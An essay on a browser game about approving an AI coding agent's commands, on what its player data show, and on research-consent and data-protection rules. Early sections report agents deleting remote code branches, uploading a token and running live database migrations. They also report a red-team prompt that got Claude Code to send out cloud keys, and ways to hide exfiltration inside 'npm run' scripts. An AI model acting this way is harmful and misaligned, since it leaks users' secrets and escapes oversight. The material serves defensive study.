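# Consent and validity in public games used to study human oversight of AI

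## A public game about approving an AI agent's commands

Human oversight of AI often consists of a person reading a short request and approving or denying it. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or editing files, as well as producing text. Many agents ask the user for approval before a step that could do damage. How well people handle these requests is hard to observe in ordinary work, and some of the evidence comes from public games, which anyone online can play and whose makers record and analyse what players do. The main example is *Continue? Y/N*, a browser game from May 2026 in which the player spends 60 seconds in charge of an imaginary coding agent. By August 2026 its author had data on more than 40,000 runs (a run is one play from start to finish) and 409,000 decisions.

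### Why a coding agent asks permission

A coding agent does software work for a user, who types a goal in ordinary language. The agent reads and changes the project's files and enters commands at the command line, the text interface through which programmers control a computer. Claude Code, a well-known coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs on the user's own machine and can reach the files, command line and network there. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a coding agent without that access would be of limited use.

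An agent's reach also makes its mistakes more serious. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of code on a remote server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to run migrations, which change a database's structure, on a live database. These agents had taken more initiative than their users wanted, without anyone attacking them.

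Attackers are a separate worry. An agent can mistake text in a web page or file for instructions, and security researchers call exploiting this weakness prompt injection. Harmful instructions can also arrive through the user. Anthropic reports that in February 2026 a researcher testing its defences tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a ready-made prompt. Among ordinary set-up steps, the prompt included instructions to read the file containing access keys for Amazon's cloud service and send its contents to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 tries.

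Claude Code's first defence was the permission prompt, a message in which an agent asks a person to approve or deny an action before taking it. The agent could read files freely but had to ask before writing a file, running a command or using the network. Anthropic reasoned that the typical user is a developer, who can read commands and knows what the dangerous ones do. Within weeks the company noticed approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to permission prompts as the number of prompts grows. Its usage data showed that people approved about 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%.

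An approval rate like that doesn't show how many of the approvals were mistakes, because most prompts concern harmless commands that should be approved. To count mistakes, someone has to put together a set of prompts and decide beforehand which ones a careful person should deny. Here, a threat is a command that the game or study counts as dangerous. Approving a threat is a miss, and denying a command that counts as safe is an overblock. The miss rate is the share of threats that people approve.

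The miss rate and the overblocking rate need to be read together, because someone can bring the miss rate to zero by denying every prompt, which gets no work out of the agent, or avoid overblocking by approving every prompt, which lets every threat through. Anthropic faced the same trade-off when it built an automatic checker to stand in for the human approver. A fast first filter stopped 8.5% of harmless actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones, though the second figure comes from only 52 real cases. A slower second check on the actions the filter had stopped cut the share of harmless actions blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%.

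The makers of agents need both numbers for people as well, because they have to choose how to keep an agent safe. They can keep asking the user, hand the decision to an automatic checker, or confine the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where it can do little harm. Anthropic has moved towards automatic checks, which it began making the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans on 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Claude Code still returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in one session, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

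### Sixty seconds with an imaginary agent

Alex Wauters, who made *Continue? Y/N*, works on AI-driven code security at Aikido Security and was previously a staff engineer at Uber. Wauters builds browser games on the side, "mostly as an excuse to explore ideas interactively". *Suffering from Agent Permission Fatigue?*, the accompanying post on Wauters's site, scalex.dev, tells readers that they are the "last line of defense" and that they can find out their permission fatigue rating in a minute.

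The screen resembles a programmer's terminal, with light text on black. A permission prompt shows a command the agent wants to run and a short description of its purpose. In a history log just above the prompt, the agent reports what it is doing and sometimes prints part of a file. The player approves or denies the command, and the next prompt appears. Approved commands don't actually run. Many commands are routine, such as `git status`, which lists the files that have changed since the last saved version of the code. Others are signs that the agent has gone badly wrong, such as `cat ~/.aws/credentials`, which prints the user's cloud access keys. Wauters's later analysis ranks 37 threats.

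Each run lasts 60 seconds, so faster players see more prompts. On the day of release, one player reported catching eight threats out of eight and another reported three out of three. The second player asked whether they had played the same game. Across all recorded runs, players averaged about ten decisions, or one every six seconds.

Players earn points for correct answers and lose points for both kinds of error, so a final score can fall below zero. The game also freezes for a couple of seconds after a wrong answer. A player who tried approving everything as fast as possible found that the pop-ups announcing a malicious command slowed the run down. Notices of overblocking were less prominent, at least in the first version, where they appeared near the bottom of the final screen.

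At the end of the game, the player receives a score, a title and a line of text to share. The title "Security-Conscious Engineer", with the boast "Not a single secret leaked", went to players who had caught every threat. At first, players could also earn it by denying every command. Wauters changed the scoring within hours, and players who deny everything now receive the title "Human Bottleneck".

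Wauters announced the game on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, on 28 May 2026, in *Show HN*, posted under the name Wirbelwind (2026). The post received 376 points, and The HN Arcade's *Issue #11* (2026), a newsletter about games posted on the site, called the game the "runaway HN hit of the week". One commenter asked to see how all the players had scored, and that evening Wauters added a chart for each statistic so that people could compare their results with everyone else's. The median score later stood at 350, and a player needed more than 2,800 to reach the top 5%. A few people skipped the prompts and sent invented results straight to the server, which scalex.dev calls "honestly, on theme". One of these results was a score of 92,573 for reviewing 465 commands in a minute.

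Wauters added the statistics used in the later analysis only after the game's release, and regretted not adding them sooner. The data therefore probably lack the earliest plays, from the first rush of visitors.

### What the players did

Wauters had published the results on scalex.dev by 10 August 2026, in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*. On average, players caught 66.3% of the threats they saw, and 35.2% of players caught every threat. Some of these players had denied nearly everything, so Wauters also counted those who caught every threat while denying at most one in five of the safe commands, and that share was 20.8%. Another 7% of players approved every prompt. Of all sessions, 32.9% ended with a negative score.

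Roughly 34% of the commands were threats, so a run of average length contained three or four, and "caught every threat" usually means catching that many. Wauters also writes of "players", but the data consist of runs, so someone who played twice presumably counts twice. At least one commenter on Hacker News had played twice.

The miss rate depended heavily on the kind of threat. scalex.dev sorts the threats into four categories:

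| Category | Examples | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Obviously destructive | `rm -rf /`, which deletes everything on the machine; `chmod -R 777 /`, which opens every file to every user | 11.7% |
| Persistent mutation | Planting a task that the computer will run on a schedule; hijacking the settings of git, the tool that tracks versions of code | 23.8% |
| Exfiltration or code execution | Sending data to an unknown server; installing a package whose name imitates a well-known one | 33.4% |
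| Scope violations | `cat ~/.aws/credentials` and `cat ~/.kube/config`, which print access keys and settings from outside the project | 35.0% |

Players were best at spotting commands that would wreck the machine. They approved commands that access credentials three times as often. Developers learn early to fear `rm -rf /`, but `cat` only prints a file, so its danger depends on which file it prints and who can read the output.

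Wauters also plotted the miss rate within runs, from the first prompt to the last, grouping runs by how many commands the player got through and leaving out people who denied everything. In every group, players improved over the first couple of commands and got worse towards the end. The companion post describes the later decline as fatigue setting in within the 60 seconds. The fuller analysis on scalex.dev allows that players may simply have rushed to fit in more commands as the clock ran down.

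Overblocking was also common. The safe command that players denied most often, in 59% of cases, was `npm config set registry`, which in the game pointed a package installer to a company's internal server. They denied `rm -rf dist/` 45% of the time. It starts like the most notorious destructive command, but it only deletes the files that the last build produced, and developers often run it before building again. The third was a command that stops whatever program is using a particular network port, which players denied 43% of the time. Some players disputed answers of this kind as soon as the game came out. Wauters argues that overblocking does more harm than losing points, because a person who keeps stopping harmless commands slows the agent down, gets tired of the interruptions, and may end up approving a malicious command.

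### The command that most players approved

Players missed `npm run analyze` more often than any other threat. They approved this command, which looks like one of the most ordinary in the game, 64.7% of the time, far above the average for any category.

npm is the standard tool for installing and running packages of JavaScript code. A JavaScript project normally contains a file called `package.json`, and in that file is a list of "scripts", each of which pairs a short name with a command. When someone enters `npm run analyze`, npm looks up "analyze" in the list and executes whatever it finds there. The official documentation by npm is blunt about this and says that the command runs "an arbitrary command" from the list. The name is only a label, which the project's developers chose and which anyone able to edit the file can attach to something else. If the list also contains scripts that npm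 recognises as belonging before or after the named one, npm runs those as well.

In the game, the history log showed the player what the script's name left out. First came a reassuring message from the agent, saying it would run the bundle analyzer already set up in the project. Below that, the log printed the script itself, a chain of programs in which each passes its output to the next. The first was `webpack-bundle-analyzer`, a real tool that reports what takes up space in the packed code a website sends to its visitors, as the word "analyze" would suggest. The last was `curl`, a program for transferring data over the network, with instructions to post everything it received to an outside server without displaying any progress. The prompt showed only three familiar words, so a player had to read to the end of the script to see that data would leave the machine.

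Wauters took the result to suggest that players may not read the log closely, "at least not in this game setting". Two other threats used the same disguise. Players approved `npm run setup` 48.0% of the time and `npm run deploy` 44.9%, the fourth and eighth highest rates among the 37 threats. Across 9,482 decisions, players missed the three disguised threats 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for all other exfiltration threats. Players were thus nearly twice as likely to approve a harmful command when it had a familiar script name, even though the harmful part was visible a few lines above.

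Outside the game, the log might not help in this way. A player on Hacker News was surprised to learn that denying `npm run build` counted as an overblock. Another commenter, dns_snek, described three ways an agent could turn that command into an attack before asking to run it. The agent could rewrite the command's entry in `package.json`, add malicious code to the file that the entry calls, or tamper with a package that the file loads. The prompt would read `npm run build` in each case. Wirbelwind agreed that people cannot catch such an attack at the prompt "even if they were perfect".

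To be sure about such a command, a developer would have to inspect every file the agent had changed since the command was last known to be safe. Few people would do that several times an hour. The problem also affects commands without "run" in them. According to npm, `npm test` uses the same list of scripts, and it is one of the two examples scalex.dev gives of a routine command. Many Claude Code users have set up standing permissions that let the agent run certain commands without asking. When a session enters automatic mode, Anthropic suspends the permissions that cover package managers' run commands, because those commands can execute any code.

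dns_snek thought the prompts were asking about the wrong thing. Developers should let the operating system confine the command, and the person should hear about it only when it tries something new, such as reading the browser's store of cookies. Wauters came to a similar conclusion from the results. Sandboxes and strict isolation should come first, and only then should developers grant agents broad permissions. A human approver is a poor fallback, in this view, because the constant prompts wear people down and the prompts often lack the context that a decision needs.

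That is a substantial conclusion to draw from a one-minute game, and scalex.dev acknowledges this, calling it "just a game and not an academic study". But the same sentence also calls it an "experiment". If it was an experiment, the people who opened the page to test their reflexes were its subjects. Had they agreed to be studied? Do their timed, scored choices show how people decide whether to approve a real agent's commands?

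## Three views of what such a game can show

There are three broad views of what the choices recorded in *Continue? Y/N* can show. Some researchers think games are among the best ways to collect data about people. A more cautious view, close to Wauters's own, is that the overall miss rate means little outside the game but the differences between commands are informative. Several people who played it in its first days saw it as a security lesson or an advertisement and doubted that it measured much.

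### Playing because they want to

The fullest argument for games comes from machine learning, where researchers need large amounts of human writing and judgement to train AI systems. They get much of it from online marketplaces that pay people for small tasks. Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2025) argue in *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (also titled *When Incentives Backfire, Data Stops Being Human*) that this arrangement spoils the data. People paid per task have a reason to hurry, and some of them now use a language model to do the work.

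A 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing is one piece of psychological evidence for this. The experimenters promised some children a reward and gave it to them, surprised others with one, and gave the rest nothing. Afterwards, the children who had expected a reward chose to draw less than the others, and their drawings were slightly worse.

Games avoid the problem because people play them for fun. The designer still sets the rules and chooses the problems, so researchers get comparable answers without paying for them. The best-known case is the ESP Game, which the computer scientist Luis von Ahn introduced in 2004. Thousands of players tagged images together and produced millions of labels, which helped start Google's image search at a time when it relied only on file names. Volunteers also take part in psychology experiments on LabintheWild, an online laboratory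 that Santy and colleagues count among the few projects that have kept people's interest and trust for years.

*Continue? Y/N* has the same attractions. Unpaid players made about 139,000 decisions about threats, if threats were 34% of the total. If one in a hundred prompts in ordinary work were a threat, a researcher would have to record almost 14 million prompts to see as many. Some of those threats would also do real damage. In the game, no computer was damaged when players approved commands that would have wiped one.

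The ESP Game is a weaker precedent for permission games than it looks, though. Its players labeled pictures. Anyone can check whether a picture shows a dog, and the label is useful whatever the player's reason for typing it. A permission game produces nothing except the players' choices, which are useful as evidence only if people would choose in much the same way at work. LabintheWild is a closer precedent because its studies are about the volunteers themselves.

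The standard that Santy and colleagues propose also poses a difficulty. They judge data by its "naturalness", meaning how well it reflects what people routinely do. Some of their best examples are ordinary products, such as robot vacuum cleaners that map a home while cleaning it and cars that record how their owners drive. The equivalent for coding agents would be a log of the approvals developers give during a working day. Spending a minute hunting for attacks is natural behaviour in a game, but it isn't obviously how people supervise agents in their routine work.

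Santy and colleagues acknowledge other limits. A game attracts people who enjoy that kind of game, so some groups will be over-represented, and its records are noisy. Contributors can also lose trust when someone uses their data in a way they hadn't expected. Some users of Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, altered or deleted their own posts to keep AI companies from training on them. Like the players of a permission game, those users had given their answers freely, but they still objected to this later use.

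### The same players and the same clock

Even if a miss rate of one in three is far from the rate in real work, the game could still show which threats people find hardest to spot. The same group of players judges every command under the same 60-second limit and scoring, so if the time limit makes players careless, it affects their judgment of all the commands.

The disguised `npm run` commands are a good test of this argument. Players missed them 52.5% of the time, compared with 28.4% for the other exfiltration threats. Chance can't explain a gap that large. The first figure comes from 9,482 decisions, so its margin of error is about one point. The margin would still be under two points if only a third of those decisions counted as independent, to allow for players who met all three commands.

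So the disguise worked in the game. scalex.dev goes a little further and concludes that a familiar script name "roughly doubles" an attack's success rate. That can't hold everywhere, because a miss rate above 50% can't double, and in a study by Anthropic people missed 86.4% of threats. If the odds of approving any threat were ten times as high outside the game, the miss rate would rise from 52.5% to about 92% for the disguised commands and from 28.4% to about 80% for the others. The disguised commands would still be harder to catch, but the gap would be about half as large.

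The order of the commands might therefore carry over, but only if the new setting affects all of them alike, and there are reasons to doubt that it would. The danger in `cat ~/.aws/credentials` is visible in the prompt, whereas `npm run analyze` looks harmless unless the player also reads the log. Players had the same time limit for both commands, but it hurt them more when there was more to read. A developer with a minute to spare might catch both equally well, while one whose agent never printed the script would have no chance of catching `npm run analyze`.

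The disguised commands also differ from the others in two ways, because they have familiar names and their harmful part is in the log. The pooled figures can't separate the effects of these two differences. An experiment could separate them by randomly assigning players to see the same harmful code in either the prompt or the log, under a familiar or an unfamiliar name, and with or without a time limit.

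The order can also depend on who is playing. One commenter under Wirbelwind's announcement on Hacker News found the game too specific to JavaScript for people unfamiliar with it. Someone who has never used npm may approve `npm run` without realising what it can do, while a JavaScript developer who knows the risk may approve it after running it many times without harm. A different mix of these players could therefore produce a different gap.

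The clearest failure is `cat ~/.zshrc`, which prints the settings file of a widely used command-line program. Players approved it 45.9% of the time, slightly more often than `npm run deploy`. The command leaks secrets for developers who keep access keys in that file, but some keep nothing private there, and one player on Hacker News publishes the file. Wauters accepts the objection and says the risk depends on a setup that the agent can't see. The command's place in the ranking therefore depends partly on how many players store keys in that file.

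Disputed cases also affect the comparison between categories. The game counted `cat ~/.zshrc` as a scope violation, along with a command that lists the file names in the user's documents folder. One player had approved the listing because it revealed only file names. Cases like these probably raise the category's miss rate, so the rate for commands that plainly expose credentials may be lower than 35.0%.

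Comparisons also require the commands to stay the same, but Wauters edited the game in its first two days. When a player pointed out that `npm install` can change which versions of packages a project uses, Wauters replaced it with the stricter `npm ci`. The next day, after another player's warning, Wauters announced that the command pointing npm to an internal server would be reclassified as a threat, but the August results still list it as safe. Some of the edits may have come before Wauters started recording the statistics, in which case they did not affect the comparison.

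### A lesson or an advertisement

On Hacker News, many players described what the game taught them. One said it gave them an idea of how security-conscious they were, and another was sharing it with co-workers. A player who scored −187 and had never used a coding agent on a programming project concluded that the commands people would run themselves differ greatly from those they would let an agent run. Someone else suggested using the game as a quiz before and after security training.

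A commenter, hastily3114, also thought the game would be useful for training, but found it "a bit too easy" because players are already on the lookout for dangerous commands. The commenter wrote that real fatigue comes from accepting hundreds of obviously safe commands over a working day, until it is easy to accept everything without really reading it. Another commenter, axod, called the prompts "a little unrepresentative" because they jump from one context to another, and suggested grouping them into more realistic sequences. For example, a long run of requests to edit files might end, without warning, in `npm publish`, which releases a package to the public.

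The harshest critic was gwerbin, who lost points for denying git commands that would set aside unfinished work, update the branch and then restore the work. gwerbin wasn't going to approve them "in the 1 minute before a meeting" without knowing the state of the project. gwerbin called the "whole premise" "pretty flawed", but found the game "interesting as an ad for the company". That suspicion is understandable, since Wauters works for the security company Aikido, but the results post recommends sandboxing in general terms and doesn't mention any Aikido product.

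Another commenter, isityettime, replied that if the safety of a command is "subtle, contextual, and contested", that strengthens the game's point. This is a fair defence of the game as an argument about permission prompts, but a weaker defence of it as a measurement of people, because a player who gets a disputed command "wrong" may have read it carefully and pictured a different project. dns_snek's attack on `npm run build` was convincing without any data from players.

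A game can both teach and measure, but the teaching affects the measurement. *Continue? Y/N* corrects players as soon as they approve a threat. Wauters tentatively attributes players' early improvement in each run to warming up, but learning what the game counts as a threat would produce the same pattern. If players were learning, their later answers would reflect the game's corrections as well as the habits they arrived with. To find out whether the learning lasts, researchers would have to retest players weeks later and compare them with developers who had never played.

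### Wauters's caveat and the retellings

Wauters's position doesn't exactly match any of these views, and the warning published with the results has changed. The original, from 5 August 2026, began "Small caveat: this was a game". Wauters wrote that players "knew they were being tested in a time-boxed challenge" and that the numbers "might be useful" for comparing threats. This was close to the view that only the comparisons count.

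The later text on scalex.dev begins its warning with "Big caveat". It drops the sentence about players knowing, though a passage further down still mentions that the game warns them about threats. Wauters now defends the time limit, arguing that pressure to ship software quickly may lead to the same rushed approvals in real work. The text also now presents the numbers as useful for judging whether a human approver is a valid safeguard.

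The caveat grew, but so did the claim. Comparing threats only requires the order of the commands to be right, whereas judging the safeguard requires some idea of how often people miss threats at work. Wauters could argue that these players missed a third of the attacks even though they expected them and earned points for finding them, so people who expect nothing will presumably miss more. That is persuasive about alertness, but the players were also in a hurry and knew nothing about the project, both of which probably made them miss more. The game alone can't show which effect is larger. The comparison with deadlines is also loose, since a developer under pressure to ship can still stop for a minute to read a log, and in the game that minute is the entire run.

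Wauters's more modest conclusion, that prompts can lack the context a decision needs, holds despite these doubts. A few clear cases are enough to show it, and `npm run analyze` is one, whatever its exact miss rate.

Some reports of the results left out the caveats. Pixee's *The Sandbox Leaked and the Human Waved It Through* (2026), a security company's newsletter from 7 August, attributes the headline finding to "a 40,000-run study" and cites the technology news site The Register. Further down, it explains that "a researcher" had logged runs of a permission game, but it doesn't mention the time limit or the high share of threats. It also sets the result beside sandbox escapes at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta as proof that both of the usual protections had "failed in public this week". The escapes involved real AI systems, while the game's players had approved imaginary commands. Pixee adds that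 human checking is weakest where prompts are most frequent. The game couldn't have shown this, because it didn't record how often each command comes up in real work.

The Japanese technology site TechFeed was more careful. It explains that threats were far more common in the game than in real use and that players knew it was a test, and it warns readers not to apply the figures directly to their work. But it misreports one figure. On scalex.dev, 20.8% of all players caught every threat without blocking many safe commands. TechFeed says instead that 20.8% of the players who caught every threat did so without blocking many safe commands, which would be only about 7% of all players.

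The disagreement between these views depends on several narrower questions. If the game is research, research and privacy rules may apply, and it matters whether people who clicked to play had agreed to take part in a study. Whether the results apply to developers in general depends on who plays and how far a very large sample can make up for unrepresentative players. The answer key, the scoring and the clock may have caused some of the errors, and the unusually high share of threats may have prevented others. Earlier games, such as the navigation game Sea Hero Quest, offer some evidence on whether people behave similarly inside and outside a game. The most direct check is to compare the players with people who didn't know which of their decisions the researchers were measuring, and with people using real agents.

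## Which research and privacy rules cover a public game

US research rules depend heavily on who runs a study and who pays for it, so a university might need an ethics board's approval to run *Continue? Y/N*, while an independent developer could put the same game online without seeking approval. European data protection law depends mainly on what the operator records about each player, so it treats the two much more alike.

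### Where informed consent comes from

Informed consent means voluntarily agreeing to take part in research after learning what it involves. In the United States, the idea is based on the Belmont Report, a statement of ethical principles that a national commission issued in 1979. The Department of Health and Human Services provides the full text on its page *Read the Belmont Report*. The commission's examples of abuse include the Tuskegee study, in which researchers withheld effective treatment from black men with syphilis to continue observing the disease.

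The commission based consent on respect for persons, which requires researchers to give people the information they need and let them make their own decisions. Valid consent has three elements: information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission suggested judging the information by what a "reasonable volunteer" would need to decide whether to help further knowledge. Someone who opens a game for fun can't decide that without knowing there is a study.

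Full disclosure can spoil a study of attention, because people who know what the researchers are measuring will watch for it. The commission therefore accepted incomplete disclosure, in which participants know they are in a study but not exactly what it measures. The goals of the research must truly require it, and the researchers may not hide any risk that is more than minimal. Where appropriate, they must also plan a debriefing to explain the study's purpose afterwards, and share the results. They must answer direct questions truthfully, and they may not withhold information merely because disclosing it would be inconvenient. Under these rules, researchers could withhold which prompts were threats, but they couldn't hide the whole study just because a consent screen might put players off.

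The Common Rule, the main US regulation on research with people, puts these principles into practice. Federal departments adopted it in 1991 and revised it heavily in 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Unless a study is exempt, an institutional review board (the US name for an ethics board) must approve it, and the researchers must normally obtain consent.

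The consent text must begin with the facts most likely to help someone decide whether to take part. It must say that the study is research and explain its purpose, length, procedures, foreseeable risks and likely benefits. It must also tell participants how far their records will be kept confidential, whom to contact, and that they can refuse or stop without penalty. Reading a form that covers all this could easily take longer than playing *Continue? Y/N*.

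A review board can waive or alter consent for a low-risk study that researchers couldn't practicably carry out otherwise. Researchers would find it hard to argue that a game with a start screen meets this condition, because they could give notice there in a sentence or two. The rule might justify leaving out of the notice which decisions they will count.

### The tests in the Common Rule

The Common Rule applies only to research, which HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". This definition depends on an activity's purpose, so the project could be research even though Wauters calls it a game. Someone who builds a game for amusement and later notices a pattern in the scores hasn't designed an investigation. But Wauters compared 37 threats and drew conclusions about human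 approvers in general, which looks much more like research. The rule's exception for journalism probably wouldn't apply, because it covers work that focuses directly on specific individuals, and the August results pool thousands of runs.

The research must also have a human subject, meaning a living person about whom an investigator obtains information. People are human subjects, even when the records are anonymous, if the investigator gets the information by interacting with them or by manipulating their surroundings for research purposes. When the investigator only uses information that already exists, the people it describes are human subjects only if it is private and the investigator could readily tell whose it is.

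The order of events therefore matters. A team that shows players threats under a time limit to study the players is manipulating their surroundings for research. A developer who made the game for fun and later studied anonymous logs could argue that the study had no human subjects. Wauters's case falls between the two, because the statistics behind the August analysis came after the release but while people were still playing.

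The rule also applies only if a federal department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates the research. The 2017 revision didn't extend it even to clinical trials without federal funding (*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, Federal Register, 2017).

Universities used to be able to tick a box on their assurance, the document in which an institution promises HHS that it will follow the Common Rule, to extend that promise to studies HHS hadn't funded. Kelly (2024), writing from within HHS's Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), explained in *The Implications of "checking the box" on Your Federalwide Assurance* that this gave OHRP authority over those studies, often to the institution's surprise. OHRP later announced that it planned to remove the box, and it updated the form in March 2026, according to its *Assurance Process FAQs*. Universities can still apply the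 Common Rule to all their research as internal policy, but OHRP won't oversee the extra studies, according to a government filing on omb.report. A team without a federal grant may therefore need a board's approval only because its employer requires it.

Research that passes all these tests can still be exempt. One exemption covers benign behavioural interventions, and the regulation gives "play an online game" as an example. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive, and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect. The researcher must also have no reason to expect that it will offend or embarrass participants. Participants must be adults who agree in advance to both the intervention and the collection of information.

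There is also a privacy condition. Researchers can meet it by recording the answers so that nobody can readily identify the players, showing that disclosure wouldn't reasonably put the players at risk, or having a board review the privacy safeguards. Anonymous records are the simplest choice for a permission game, because an employer might hold it against a programmer if a named record showed them approving `rm -rf /`.

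If researchers mislead players about the nature or purpose of the study, the exemption applies only to players who agreed beforehand to take part in research, knowing that they would be unaware of its purpose or misled about it.

SACHRP's *Recommendations on Benign Behavioral Intervention* (2017) requires meaningful agreement from participants, but not explicit consent. SACHRP is a committee that advises the US health secretary, and its recommendations aren't binding. People who are "simply made aware that research data will be collected" while they voluntarily do a computer task may count as having agreed. The committee also accepted the stress of a timed task and anxiety about performance, but not a simulated dating app that rejected every student who used it, because many would feel humiliated. A negative score and the title "Human Bottleneck" are mild compared with that rejection.

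On this view, the game would have to tell players something, but a sentence on the start screen could be enough. The committee gives the example of a study that changes the timing of a pedestrian signal and films people crossing the road. Even if the change is harmless, the study isn't exempt on this ground unless those people agreed in advance.

The age limit is hard to apply to a game that anyone can open, because a university would need some way to keep children's runs out of the study. A separate exemption for cognitive and aptitude tests doesn't require prior agreement and can cover some studies of children. A team that only tested how well people spot threats might try to use it. But the committee thought this exemption was unavailable if a study includes an intervention, and randomly giving some players less time would surely count as one.

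### A university, a company and a developer

If a university team with a federal grant built *Continue? Y/N* to study approval decisions, the project would be research with human subjects at an institution that the rule covers. It would probably be exempt if the players were adults, the records were anonymous and a notice told players about the research. If the team left out the notice, it would most likely need a board's approval and either full consent or a waiver.

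University teams often do more than this exemption requires. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) compared AI models with 106 people recruited through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. A review board had approved the experiment, in which participants played ten short games for two minutes each. The team publicly released a tenth of its games, along with the participants' gameplay data.

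Another approach is to ask for consent once for many studies. *The Morality Game* (Stanley, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Michigan platform where participants register with an email address and read a general consent form covering every experiment. A general form can't explain the purpose of an experiment designed later, so it helps that researchers can upload their own consent and debriefing forms.

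The Common Rule normally doesn't cover an AI company that pays for the same permission game itself. Some of what companies do with games wouldn't count as research anyway. Google's *Privacy Notice* (2025) for its game AI Quests describes collecting anonymous, aggregated figures, such as average completion times, which Google uses only to improve the game. Publishing those figures as findings about how people think would be closer to research, but the rule still wouldn't apply without federal involvement.

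Different rules can apply when a company works with a university. According to OHRP, an institution is generally engaged in human subjects research when its staff obtain data by interacting with people for research, obtain identifiable private information, or obtain the participants' consent. The university's obligations would apply if a professor helped run the game, but might not if the professor received only anonymous results from the company. That arrangement was also part of the dispute over Facebook's experiment on its users' feeds.

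Like the company, a lone developer without federal funding is outside the Common Rule. Wauters apparently had none, so the rule probably didn't apply even if the August analysis was research.

State law can apply where the federal rules don't. Maryland forbids any "person" to conduct research on a human subject unless it follows the federal regulations, according to FindLaw's *Maryland Code, Health-General*. The Maryland Attorney General describes the law as covering all research conducted in the state, whoever funds it, and can ask a court to stop unlawful studies. A developer in Baltimore might therefore have duties that a developer in another state doesn't. It is less clear whether research is "conducted in Maryland" when someone there plays a game run from elsewhere.

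### Data protection in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers the processing of personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person, whether or not the activity is research and whoever pays for it. It applies to operators based in the EU, and to operators elsewhere who offer services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there. It exempts purely personal or household activities, but the EU's Court of Justice held in *Lindqvist* (2003) that publishing people's data on a website open to everyone doesn't qualify. A hobbyist who records thousands of strangers would also struggle to claim the exemption.

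A log of approvals without names may still be personal data. *Continue? Y/N* sends scores to a server, and a web server normally receives each visitor's IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. In *Breyer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that a changing IP address can be personal data for a website operator if the operator has legal means to identify the visitor through the internet provider. If the game's log and the server's log both record times, the operator may be able to match a run to an address. Deleting the addresses promptly, or never linking them to runs, makes it easier to argue that the play data are anonymous and therefore outside the GDPR.

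Telling repeat players from new ones would improve measurement, but the operator would have to give each player a lasting identifier, which would make the log much more likely to be personal data.

The Court returned to the question in September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from a bank's shareholders and creditors, replaced their names with codes, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that such coded data aren't necessarily personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. But the agency's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on whether the agency itself could identify them when it collected the comments, which it could. The case arose under the parallel regulation for EU institutions, which defines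 personal data in the same way. Similarly, if a game company sent coded logs to a university, the logs might be anonymous for the university, but the company would still have to tell its players who would receive their data.

The GDPR also requires a legal basis for processing personal data. Consent is one, but it has to be a clear and informed choice that is as easy to withdraw as to give. A private operator can instead rely on legitimate interests if it can show that it needs the data for a lawful purpose and that the players' interests don't outweigh that purpose. Players can object to this use. Public universities generally rely on their public tasks. So a game can comply with the GDPR without asking for consent, even where research ethics would require it.

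Whatever the legal basis, the operator has to tell players who is collecting their data and why, how long it will keep the data, and what rights they have. The GDPR relaxes this duty for researchers who get data from another source, but it has no general research exemption for data collected directly from the person. A permission game that records personal data therefore needs a notice when play begins.

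If an operator collected play data for another purpose, such as running a scoreboard, the GDPR treats later use for scientific research as compatible with that purpose, provided there are safeguards such as keeping no more data than necessary. Privately funded research can qualify, but in 2020 the EU's data protection authorities described scientific research as work that follows the methodological and ethical standards of its field. Calling a project "just a game" may help keep it outside US research rules, but it weakens the case for treating the project as research under the GDPR.

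The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 amended the UK's version of the GDPR. Its definition of scientific research includes commercial work that can reasonably be described as scientific. People can consent to an area of research before its exact purposes are known. Researchers who already hold people's data don't have to tell them about a new research use if doing so would take disproportionate effort.

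The European Commission proposed related changes in November 2025 in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would write into the GDPR that the same information can be personal data for one holder and not for another. It would also define scientific research and create an exception to the duty to inform people when researchers collect data from them directly. These changes were still proposals when *Continue? Y/N* came out in May 2026, so they didn't relax its author's duties at launch.

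### Rules that come with publication

Researchers whom no statute covers may still face ethical requirements when they try to publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Authors who studied people must state whether they included the participants' instructions and details of any pay, and whether they obtained any ethics approval that their country or institution requires. Under the conference's code of ethics, researchers without a formal review process can use an informal equivalent, such as review by peers. That would suit a lone developer, though publishing a blog post requires no such check.

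The Association of Internet Researchers can't enforce its guidelines, whose third edition dates from 2019. It encourages researchers to consider consent and possible harm at every stage, from planning to publication, but recognises that asking everyone in a very large data set for consent may be impractical. A game's operator has less excuse for not asking than someone who collects millions of old posts, because the operator can show every player a notice before they start.

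These codes leave open who counts as a research participant, and machine learning researchers have had trouble with that question. Kaushik, Lipton and London examined it for crowdworkers, people researchers pay to do small online tasks, in *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022). Their argument depends on the words "about whom" in the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. In medicine, information from a patient is usually also information about that patient. A crowdworker who labels a photograph, however, supplies information about the photograph, and is a human subject only if the researchers also study the worker.

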